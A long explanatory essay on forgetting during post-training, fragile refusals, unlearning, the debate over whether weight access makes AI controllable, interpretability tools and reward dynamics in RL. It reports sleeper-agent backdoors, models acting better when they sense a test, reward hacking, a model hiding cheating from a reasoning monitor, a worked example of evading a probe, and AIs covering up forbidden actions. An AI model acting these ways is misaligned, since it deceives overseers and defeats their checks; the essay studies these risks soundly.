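Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. When trained from scratch, they forgot about as much as smaller ones, which agrees with McCloskey and Cohen's finding that extra hidden units did not stop their network from forgetting. Pretraining still helped when the researchers ended the pretrained networks' training on the first task early, so that they were no better at it than the networks trained from scratch. It also reduced the overlap between a network's representations of different categories, as Hetherington had found in much smaller networks. Ramasesh and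 colleagues found even less overlap in larger networks.

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that pretrained weights lie in flatter regions, where a small change raises the loss only slightly. Near a minimum, moving a weight by d raises the loss by about ½cd², where c is the curvature. A move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if c is 100, but only 0.005 if c is 1. Some researchers now aim for flatness, as in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

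The evidence on scale is mixed. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) mentions a study in which longer training cancelled the benefit of a larger network. Ramasesh and colleagues worked mostly with images and ran only preliminary tests on language models, so other researchers had to find out how much a chatbot forgets during post-training.

### What language models forget in post-training

Comparing a model's average scores before and after post-training can hide changes in which questions it answers correctly. A model could get 60 of 100 questions right both times, even if it now gets ten wrong that it used to get right and ten right that it used to get wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted such changes question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*.

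The questions were multiple-choice, so the method also had to allow for lucky guesses. In the example, the model gets 40 questions wrong. If there are four options and it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, or about 13. The method uses the model's overall error rate, 40%, as the chance that each of these 13 will be wrong the second time. Luck then accounts for about five of the ten lost answers, and the other five count as forgetting.

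This correction may be too small. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, a lucky guess becomes a wrong answer three times out of four, and luck alone could explain all ten losses. But real models do not guess completely at random, and one that tends to repeat its guesses would change fewer answers by luck. The exact amounts of forgetting are uncertain, but the method is unlikely to miss large losses.

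Harmon and colleagues applied it to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 sets of test questions. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Training models to follow instructions made them lose some knowledge, especially about culture, but improved their mathematics. Training base models to reason step by step caused similar losses and brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot somewhat less.

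Earlier studies had often reported severe forgetting, and in one of them it got worse as models grew. Harmon and colleagues say their results differ because those experiments did not match how developers actually post-train models. The breadth of the training data seems to be part of the explanation. Some models trained heavily on programming alone showed consistently high forgetting, while models trained on a wider mix showed less. But the researchers could not find one factor that explained all their results with large training sets.

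Many of the "forgotten" answers were probably still in the model. Some programming models answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside computer code, so the scoring software marked them wrong. Giving a model a few examples of the right format helped. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that an answer may seem lost because of a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

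This mostly helps developers, who can usually add skills to a pretrained model without ruining what it knows. It also makes ordinary post-training less likely to remove dangerous knowledge as a side effect.

### When old training gets in the way

Early training can also make it harder for a network to learn something new. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks first on pictures with random labels, and then on pictures with mostly correct labels. These networks ended up less accurate than identical networks that had started with correct labels, even though they were capable of learning the task and no longer gave many of the random answers. Larger networks lost much less accuracy, apparently because they used different units for the new task.

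Harwani and Zheng found a similar effect in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training ended up worse at predicting English than models trained on English throughout. The English-only models trained on more English in total, so the comparison is not quite even. But replacing 30% of the training steps with English examples that would otherwise have come later reduced the gap and improved the models' combined score on English and the earlier material.

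So when a developer corrects a model late in training, what the model learned earlier still affects the result. These results suggest that introducing desired behaviour early may help, although Harwani and Zheng tested languages and subjects, not safety.

### Refusals are easier to lose than facts

Post-training also teaches chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and multiple-choice questions do not show whether this behaviour survives further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested whether it does in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a particular job. The researchers fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and then gave them several hundred harmful requests.

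Fine-tuning for one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the share of requests that got a seriously harmful answer from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat, and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But nobody had tried to make these models less safe, and a business adapting a chatbot for customer service could have caused the same damage without noticing.

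A simplified example shows how training on helpful answers can weaken refusals. Suppose a model complies with a request when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and refuses when it is negative. One input is on for every request and has a weight of 1. Another is on only for dangerous requests and has a weight of −2. Ordinary requests score 1 and dangerous ones score −1, so the model refuses only the dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary requests, all of them answered, then raises the first weight to 2.5. Dangerous requests now score 0.5, and the model complies. The −2 weight hasn't changed, but it no longer outweighs the general tendency to answer.

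Most facts are less exposed to this kind of interference. Learning to answer customers' emails has little to do with the capital of Peru, but it does overlap with refusing, because every email is a request that the model must either answer or refuse. Pretraining also presents common facts many times in different contexts, while refusals come mainly from a much shorter stage at the end of training. Harmon and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, because several of their models kept their knowledge but lost habits learned in post-training, such as answering in the requested format.

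People also tolerate less forgetting when a chatbot has learned to refuse dangerous requests than when it has learned facts. It is still useful if it forgets 3% of its trivia, but it is dangerous if it answers 3% of requests for help with a weapon.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi and another group of colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed how models began their replies. A reply that started with a refusal usually stayed harmless, but the training had much less effect on the later part of a reply. Fine-tuning could therefore undo much of the safety training by changing the first few words.

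### Keeping refusals during further training

The same paper tested a defence based on this diagnosis, which penalised large changes to the first few tokens of a model's replies during fine-tuning and left the later tokens freer to change. Ordinary fine-tuning on a dialogue-summarising task raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to about 23%. With the penalty, the rate was about 3%, and the summaries were almost as good.

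A simpler remedy is to adjust the training settings. Minseon Kim and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor settings cause much of the damage. By choosing a better step size, number of examples per step and number of steps, they cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. They counted unsafe replies by keyword search, which is a crude measure. They preserved safety even better by also keeping a running average of the weights during training, so that no single step could move the model far from its starting point.

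Harmon and colleagues tried to recover lost knowledge by averaging some models' weights from before and after post-training, but the averaged models were often worse than the post-trained ones. They suspected that the two sets of weights had moved too far apart. A running average avoids such a large gap because it combines weights from many small steps.

Developers can also mix examples of refusals into the new training data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Hetherington and Seidenberg used essentially the same method in 1989, when they kept training their network on some of the ones while it learned the twos.

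All these defences work only if whoever trains the model cooperates, so they can help a company adapt a model without making it dangerous, but they can't stop someone who wants to remove its refusals. Even a careful company has to repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, because the earlier tests were run on a model with different weights.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

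In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed a more general reason why post-training is fragile. They argued that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to move them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, somewhat as a stretched spring returns to its original length.

Their theory treats a model as a device for compressing all its training data at once. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so a change in behaviour shows up as a change in how well the model compresses each set of data. When a small new set arrives, the theory predicts that compression of the post-training data will change more than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly

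size of pretraining data / size of post-training data

If a model has seen 15 trillion tokens in pretraining and 15 billion in post-training, the factor is 1,000.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Models with more training on positive reviews lost the positive tone faster. The decline was steep until the models were roughly back to their pretrained behaviour, then slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers found a similar pattern with safe and unsafe answers.

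Ordinary gradient descent could produce part of this pattern. A model that writes very positive reviews makes large errors on negative ones, so its first training steps are large, and they shrink as it gets closer to the new target. The theory's assumption that the model compresses all its data together is also questionable, because fine-tuning on new data doesn't involve the pretraining data. Nothing pulls the weights back like a spring. The experiments support the claim that post-training is easy to undo more strongly than they support the compression theory's explanation for it.

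These results can be reconciled with those of Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that larger pretrained networks forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well networks kept a skill that drew heavily on pretraining, during which the networks had seen millions of pictures of animals and objects. Ji and colleagues measured how well models kept a behaviour that went against what pretraining had taught them. If pretraining is what lasts, a larger model can be better at keeping that skill and worse at keeping that behaviour.

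The same reasoning applies to attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. "Unlearning" methods train a model to stop producing particular information, such as facts that would help someone make a weapon. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of these methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), using a modern version of the savings measure. They applied each method to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The facts were independent of one another, so the model could not work out the others from those it had relearned.

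Retraining a model on part of the old material brought back the rest, as it had in Hinton and Plaut's much smaller network. For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88% of the accuracy that the model had before unlearning. The unlearning methods had mostly stopped the models from giving the answers but left the information in the weights. A developer who tests an unlearned model only by asking it questions could therefore conclude that it is safe to release, even though a little further training would bring the knowledge back.

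## Does full access to a network's weights make it controllable?

The researchers who tested unlearning could read and change every weight in their models, yet much of the knowledge they tried to remove survived. People who simulate neural networks on computers have had such access since the 1950s, because a simulated network is a list of numbers that its owner can print out or overwrite. Some people infer from this access that AI will be easy to control, while others reply that being able to read a trillion numbers is little help to someone who does not know what they mean.

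### The argument from access

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a halt to AI research partly because neural networks are "white boxes". In software testing, a white-box tester can see the program's code, while a black-box tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents and teachers cannot see or set the roughly 100 trillion connections in a child's brain. They have to work from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Most people still turn out reasonably kind, but the method is unreliable.
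2. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network at almost no cost.
3. Backpropagation puts this access to use. For any criterion that developers can specify, it computes how to change all the weights at once to improve the result.
4. A secret plan to harm people would not help a model earn good ratings. Gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, so it would almost surely weaken the plan.

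Belrose called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" and cited the brain's innate reward system as a precedent. That system also changes connections directly. Its rules are much cruder, yet it reliably gives people empathy, parental feelings and a desire for revenge.

Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded the argument in an essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. They added that developers control everything a model reads or sees in a test and can reset its memory, so they can repeat an experiment exactly. They also expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

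That last expectation is hard to meet. If ten handovers each have an independent 99% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time. Keeping the total risk of failure to 1% would require each handover to fail only about once in 1,000 times.

### What "white box" was supposed to mean

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, replied after skimming the essay. He thought having the weights was a reason for hope, but that slow progress in understanding them undermined that hope. He also expected research into how models work to show people how to build more capable models before it showed them how to build safe ones.

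Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, in which "white box" referred to optimisation and had almost nothing to do with understanding a network. Pope claimed that a procedure which can use every weight controls a system better than one that works from outside, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

Pope is right that training does not require understanding. When we trained the two-weight network by hand in the first section, we raised w1 from 0.5 to 0.55 without asking what the hidden unit stood for. Turing expected much the same of the child machine's teacher.

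This clarification does not resolve Soares's other main objection, which is that a model can learn what people want without caring about it. A model that behaves well in training may therefore stop doing so when it becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Soares compared this with evolution, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented birth control. Pope rejected the comparison because evolution and gradient descent work too differently for one to be a guide to the other. He also argued that human values are easy to learn, so a model would act on them well before it could destroy civilisation.

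Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" and agreeing on two facts instead. The first is that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches to the left in thin air could explain its behaviour fairly quickly. The second is that anyone with a language model's weights can run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

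Byrnes was still much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose. He argued that some people would not use even an easy method of control, either from carelessness or because they wanted an AI that pursued its own goal. Belrose replied that the 1% figure excluded misuse, and that good people have mostly managed to keep dangerous ones in check.

Byrnes also expected future AI to keep learning while in use, as brains do. Each experiment would then change the system, so developers could no longer repeat it exactly. Belrose answered that developers could include this learning in their tests, and that the argument holds wherever they use white-box optimisation. The early record partly supports Byrnes on this point, because engineers whose networks kept learning could not rely on tests alone.

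In a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose had already offered a way to narrow the disagreement. Belrose took "internalizing" a goal to mean continuing to pursue it in new situations, which makes the question one of how networks generalise. Soares would presumably agree that the danger lies in new situations, but the two disagree about how far good behaviour in training will generalise.

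### Grown and not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew the opposite conclusion from the same training method in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lincoln Quirk quotes their summary in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*: "Engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it."

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasoning in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of their book's online supplement. Engineers write and understand the code that adjusts a network's numbers, but the finished AI consists of the numbers themselves, which almost nobody looks at. An expert can therefore know a great deal about training while knowing very little about the AI it produced. When people demand a new ability, training finds a set of numbers that mostly provides it, without any engineer choosing how. They conclude that engineers have far less ability to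 shape such systems than they would if they understood them.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes the premise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes AI systems as grown more than built, a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of the supplement, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opacity. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded that the claim was false.

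Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its builders could have said exactly what each number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. They do not derive these figures from anything, so the range mainly shows how far off they think the goal is.

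Some of their claims about the training method are too strong. They write that the optimiser adjusts the network's weights "by trial and error", but backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight instead of trying each one. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time* says that nobody in the twentieth century could make gradient descent work on a network with several layers between input and output, but the family-tree network of 1986 had three hidden layers. Training much deeper networks did take many more years of work.

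Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. This complaint is stronger against the prediction that everyone will die than against the claim that nobody knows what training has built, because researchers can check the latter by examining a model's internals.

The argument is weak where it infers that people can't control a network because they don't understand its internal workings. Pomerleau did not choose ALVINN's hidden features, but he could still correct its steering by adding the right training examples. To choose those examples, he needed to know which situations were missing from the training data.

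### Behaviour that training leaves alone

Gradient descent has access to every weight, but it changes a weight only if doing so affects the loss on the training examples. Suppose a unit's output is

y = w·x + v·t

Here x is 1 for every request, and t is 1 only when the prompt mentions a certain date. If d is the desired output, the loss changes with v at the rate (y − d) × t. When no training example mentions the date, t is always 0, so this rate is also 0. If v was −2 before training, it is still −2 afterwards, however badly the network would behave when a prompt mentions the date.

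Belrose could answer that training also favours simplicity, and weight decay does shrink idle weights. If each step multiplies v by 0.999, 5,000 steps reduce it from −2 to about −0.01. But developers often use much weaker decay in post-training. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step removes only a millionth of the weight, so 5,000 steps would leave v at about −1.99.

Real networks use the same weights for many tasks, so training on other things may disturb v anyway. One participant in the debate suggested that catastrophic forgetting shows how readily gradient descent reuses whatever a network is not currently using, so an idle plot would not last long. Experiments on forgetting support part of this, since training can ruin abilities that nobody meant to change. But the damage depends on how much those abilities overlap with the new material, and an ability that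 seems forgotten may return after a little retraining. Forgetting also does not give developers a way to choose what gradient descent erases.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a case like the date example. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from inserting the holes, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. In a related test, training on attempts to provoke bad behaviour made some models better at recognising their real trigger.

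The researchers deliberately put these habits in, so the experiment does not show that they arise by themselves, but it does count against the fourth step of Belrose's argument. The researchers had full access to the weights and used gradient descent, yet a harmful tendency remained because their safety training did not bring it out.

Developers who know about an unwanted behavior can use examples of it to train the network against it. If the behavior does not appear in tests, they would have to discover it by inspecting the network's internals. Inspection therefore matters more to the argument from access than Pope allowed.

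### How early researchers read their networks

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg faced this problem in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). Their network, NETtalk, took seven letters at a time and was trained to output the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units, far more than the six that had revealed features such as nationality in the family-tree network. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for a typical input, so there was no single unit to look at for each sound.

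They therefore compared whole patterns of activity. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as the "c" in "cat", they averaged the activity of the hidden units over many words. They then used cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the two most similar patterns or groups until all of them form one tree. The tree's main division separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had given the network that distinction. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound.

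The researchers repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were nearly the same. So a network can be usefully described at a level where the individual weights do not matter. The tree described how NETtalk sorted its inputs, but not how it got from a pattern to a pronunciation.

In the 1990s, others tried to turn networks into rules that a person could check. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) looked for groups of similar weights. Suppose a unit fires when its total input exceeds 5, and its three important inputs have weights of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. It takes any two active inputs to make the unit fire, so the unit follows the rule "at least two of these three". The extracted rules classified stretches of DNA about as accurately as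 the networks did.

But the networks were unusually easy to interpret. Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' existing rules before training them, which gave many of the units a known meaning from the start.

Mark Craven and Shavlik dropped this requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Their program, Trepan, used a network to classify as many made-up cases as it needed, then built a decision tree that imitated the network's answers. In a test on diagnosing heart disease, the tree's fidelity, the share of new cases on which it agreed with the network, was about 94%. The tree diagnosed 81.8% of cases correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network.

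Trepan, one of the most general methods of the period for explaining networks, did not use the network's weights. High fidelity is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, because a tree that left out something the network does once in 1,000 cases could still agree with it 99.9% of the time.

### Why a single unit can stand for several concepts

Trepan's trees were readable partly because their inputs had names, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A language model's inputs are tokens, and the concepts that matter, such as sarcasm or a security hole, appear only as patterns inside the network. A model also tends to represent more concepts than it has units.

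Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes small experiments in which researchers at Anthropic gave a network more concepts than units. With two units and five concepts, the network arranged the concepts like the corners of a pentagon:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
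| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Someone who watches only unit 1 will see it respond to A, B and E, and may conclude that it has no clear meaning. To look for a concept, we multiply each unit's activity by that unit's number in the concept's row and add the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. If we count any reading above 0.5 as a detection, we correctly detect only A.

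Now suppose A and C are both present. The activities add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The readings for A and C are each only 0.19, while the reading for B is 0.62, so we would wrongly report B and miss A and C.

A network can tolerate such errors if its concepts rarely occur together, and tolerating them lets it represent five concepts with two units. This is an extreme version of the distributed representations described in 1986. The researcher's task is harder in a real model than the table suggests, because the researcher has to find the rows without knowing how many there are.

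### Finding features in large models

Since 2023, a popular way to look for the missing rows has been to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of one layer of the first. The autoencoder has many more units than that layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's activity while keeping nearly all of its own units off, so each unit tends to respond to one concept, or feature. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in one of its models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model generated replies identifying itself as the bridge.

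Researchers then tried to trace how features lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the features helped cause the answer. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

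Researchers can also sometimes use what they read inside a network to fix a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent laboratory, with a model that wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active units usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed these units, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that a similar error in a five-line program would be trivial to correct.

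Sparse autoencoders were less impressive as working tools. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler detectors, called probes, were better at recognising harmful requests. A probe works like the sensor in the layer controller described earlier. Researchers at Anthropic had already used one to detect, from the activity of their sleeper agents, when the models were about to misbehave. The probe gave a higher reading to a triggered prompt than to an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, but the habit may have been easy to find because the researchers had created it artificially.

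In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on safety problems, judging its methods by measurable results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its ordinary test results had slightly overstated how well it behaved.

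### Turning activity into words

Some of the newest tools aim to describe a model's activity in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model they were studying, one to turn a list of activity values into a short text and the other to recover the values from that text alone. If the recovered values are close to the originals, the text must have carried much of the information. This resembles Pomerleau's test for unfamiliar roads, in which ALVINN had to reproduce the camera image from a few hidden units.

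This training rewards accurate recovery and does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. They used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed such findings by other methods, which matters because a fluent explanation can be wrong. In a separate exercise, AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

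Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the mathematics of backpropagation to read a network instead of changing it. It calculates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's later output, and averages this effect over many positions in many texts. Applying the average to new activity suggests which concepts the layer currently represents.

One extreme value can distort the average. Suppose a unit's measured effects on the word "Texas" at four positions are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and −6. The average is about −0.8, which suggests that the unit suppresses "Texas", but without the last value it is 0.9. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts a layer's activity into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

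### Anthropic's change of aims

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned to work likely to help with safety now or within about 18 months. Work on tools that translate a network's activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already builds monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

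The change was also a response to the models' abilities and behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports the same trend in frontier models. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators now use interpretability to find out why models behave this way.

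These incidents count against the argument from access. The developers could read every weight and had trained the models at length, but this had not been enough to find and correct these tendencies before they caused trouble. Gradient descent may still be able to remove them.

### Why better reading may not be enough

Belrose's argument lacks a reliable detector of bad intentions. If developers had one, they could add its reading to the loss and use gradient descent to reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why not just read the AI’s thoughts?* that this might only teach a model to hide its thoughts from the detector.

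Training a network to lower a probe's reading could hide a thought from the probe without removing it. For example, a probe might multiply the activities of two units by 1 and 2 and add the results. If the network represents the thought with activities of 1 and 2, the reading is 5. Training can bring the reading to zero by removing this pattern, or by changing it to 2 and −1, since 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If later layers adapt to the new pattern, the thought remains and still has its effect, but the probe no longer detects it.

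Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar in 2025 when they penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model continued to cheat but mentioned it less. Developers can avoid this by using a detector only to check a model, not to train it. They can then learn that something is wrong, but they have no automatic way to fix it.

Belrose and Pope's argument is well supported for faults that show up in training and that developers can measure. For these faults, access to the weights gives developers an advantage over parents and animal trainers, and they can use it without understanding how the network works. The evidence does not support the further claim that gradient descent will also remove harmful tendencies that never affect the training score.

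Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet say in detail what training has produced, and the change of aims at two leading laboratories is strong evidence for this. But their claim that this ignorance leaves engineers little ability to shape a model is too broad. Every day, developers shape models they do not understand, and partial readings of models' internals have already been used to expose hidden behaviour and correct some errors. Ignorance is most harmful when developers need to predict how a model will behave in situations they have not tested.

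## What changed when networks were pretrained on text?

In the 1980s, researchers trained a network on the behaviour they wanted from it. ALVINN was trained to output the right steering direction, and the digit reader to output the right digit. If the loss was low on new examples as well as the training examples, the network behaved as intended.

A language model is instead trained first to predict the next word of text that people wrote for their own reasons. Few people want a next-word predictor for its own sake, so developers use post-training to select the behaviour they do want from everything the model has learned to imitate.

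### The loss for one word

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "She put the kettle on the stove", and the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.25. The loss for that word is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, and certainty would give 0. Pretraining lowers the average of this loss over trillions of tokens.

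The backward pass starts much as it did in 1986. The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that attention uses. The loss changes with each score at the rate p − d, the output minus the target, where p is the token's probability and d is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others. Suppose the next token is "stove", and it and three other words each have a probability of 0.25. The rate is −0.75 for "stove" and 0.25 for each of the others. Subtracting each rate from its score, a step of size 1, would raise the probability of "stove" to e / (e + 3) ≈ 0.48.

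Elman's 1990 network also predicted the next word, but it was trained on sentences generated by a computer program. People wrote the text on the internet, and they differ in what they want and how they treat others.

### Why a low loss does not settle a model's character

Suppose the training data contains many complaints about noisy neighbours, and the next reply is helpful 70% of the time, a joke 20% of the time and cruel 10% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.80 for the kind of reply. A model that gives a helpful reply a probability of 90% and each of the others 5% has a loss of about 0.97. Gradient descent would therefore raise the second model's probability of a cruel reply from 5% until it matched the 10% in the data.

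A model with a low loss can imitate all three kinds of writer, and which one it imitates depends on the text so far. Given a question, a pretrained model may not answer it but continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. *Desired behaviors*, an article about the ethics of machine learning, quotes Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who contrasted "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" with following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

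The digit reader's loss measured how well it read the training images, which was the skill its designers wanted. The pretraining loss does not measure helpfulness or honesty on any example, so lowering it further cannot by itself make a model helpful or honest.

### Selecting behaviour by examples

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods: training on examples, on human preferences, and on rewards that a program can verify.

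In the first method, developers collect good replies and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before. Examples can show a format, a tone and the right reply to particular requests, but not why a reply was right. A hundred polite refusals to explain how to pick a lock are consistent with a rule against helping burglars, a rule against discussing locks, and a rule against answering anything that begins with "How do I". How the model generalises from them depends largely on what it learned in pretraining.

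Training examples can also teach a model things that people can't see by reading them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers had a misaligned model, one whose behaviour conflicted with what people want, generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

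### Selecting behaviour by rewards

The other two methods use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With human preferences, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

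P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. To train InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI first trained a model on examples, then built a reward model, and then used RL to raise the reward model's scores. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the output, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote. According to Lambert, RL now on balance takes more computing power than pretraining.

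*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that in both pretraining and training on examples, the model imitates a fixed set of data, whereas in RL it learns from its own output. A model that makes a mistake during RL therefore gets practice continuing from it, which partly solves the problem that led Pomerleau to shift ALVINN's camera images.

Rewards also let a model find solutions that nobody could have demonstrated. But a reward specifies a result, which a model may reach in several ways. For example, a program can pass its tests by solving the problem or by recognising the test cases. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games with loopholes in their rules or scoring, and models often learned to exploit them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a different fault in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The people who design or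 supply rewards often reward a step towards their goal as well as the goal itself, so a model can learn to pursue the step for its own sake.

When two strategies earn the same reward, the one that was already more common has an advantage. Suppose a model solves a coding problem honestly in 30% of its attempts, cheats in 10% and fails in 60%. Honest solutions and cheating both earn 1, and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. In the simplest form of RL, the score behind each strategy changes on average by

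step size × share of attempts × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, this gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for honest solutions and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for cheating. The step raises the ratio of honest solutions to cheating from 3 to about 3.4. If cheating had started with the larger share, its lead would have grown instead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, lists such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the reasons to care about a model's character before heavy RL begins.

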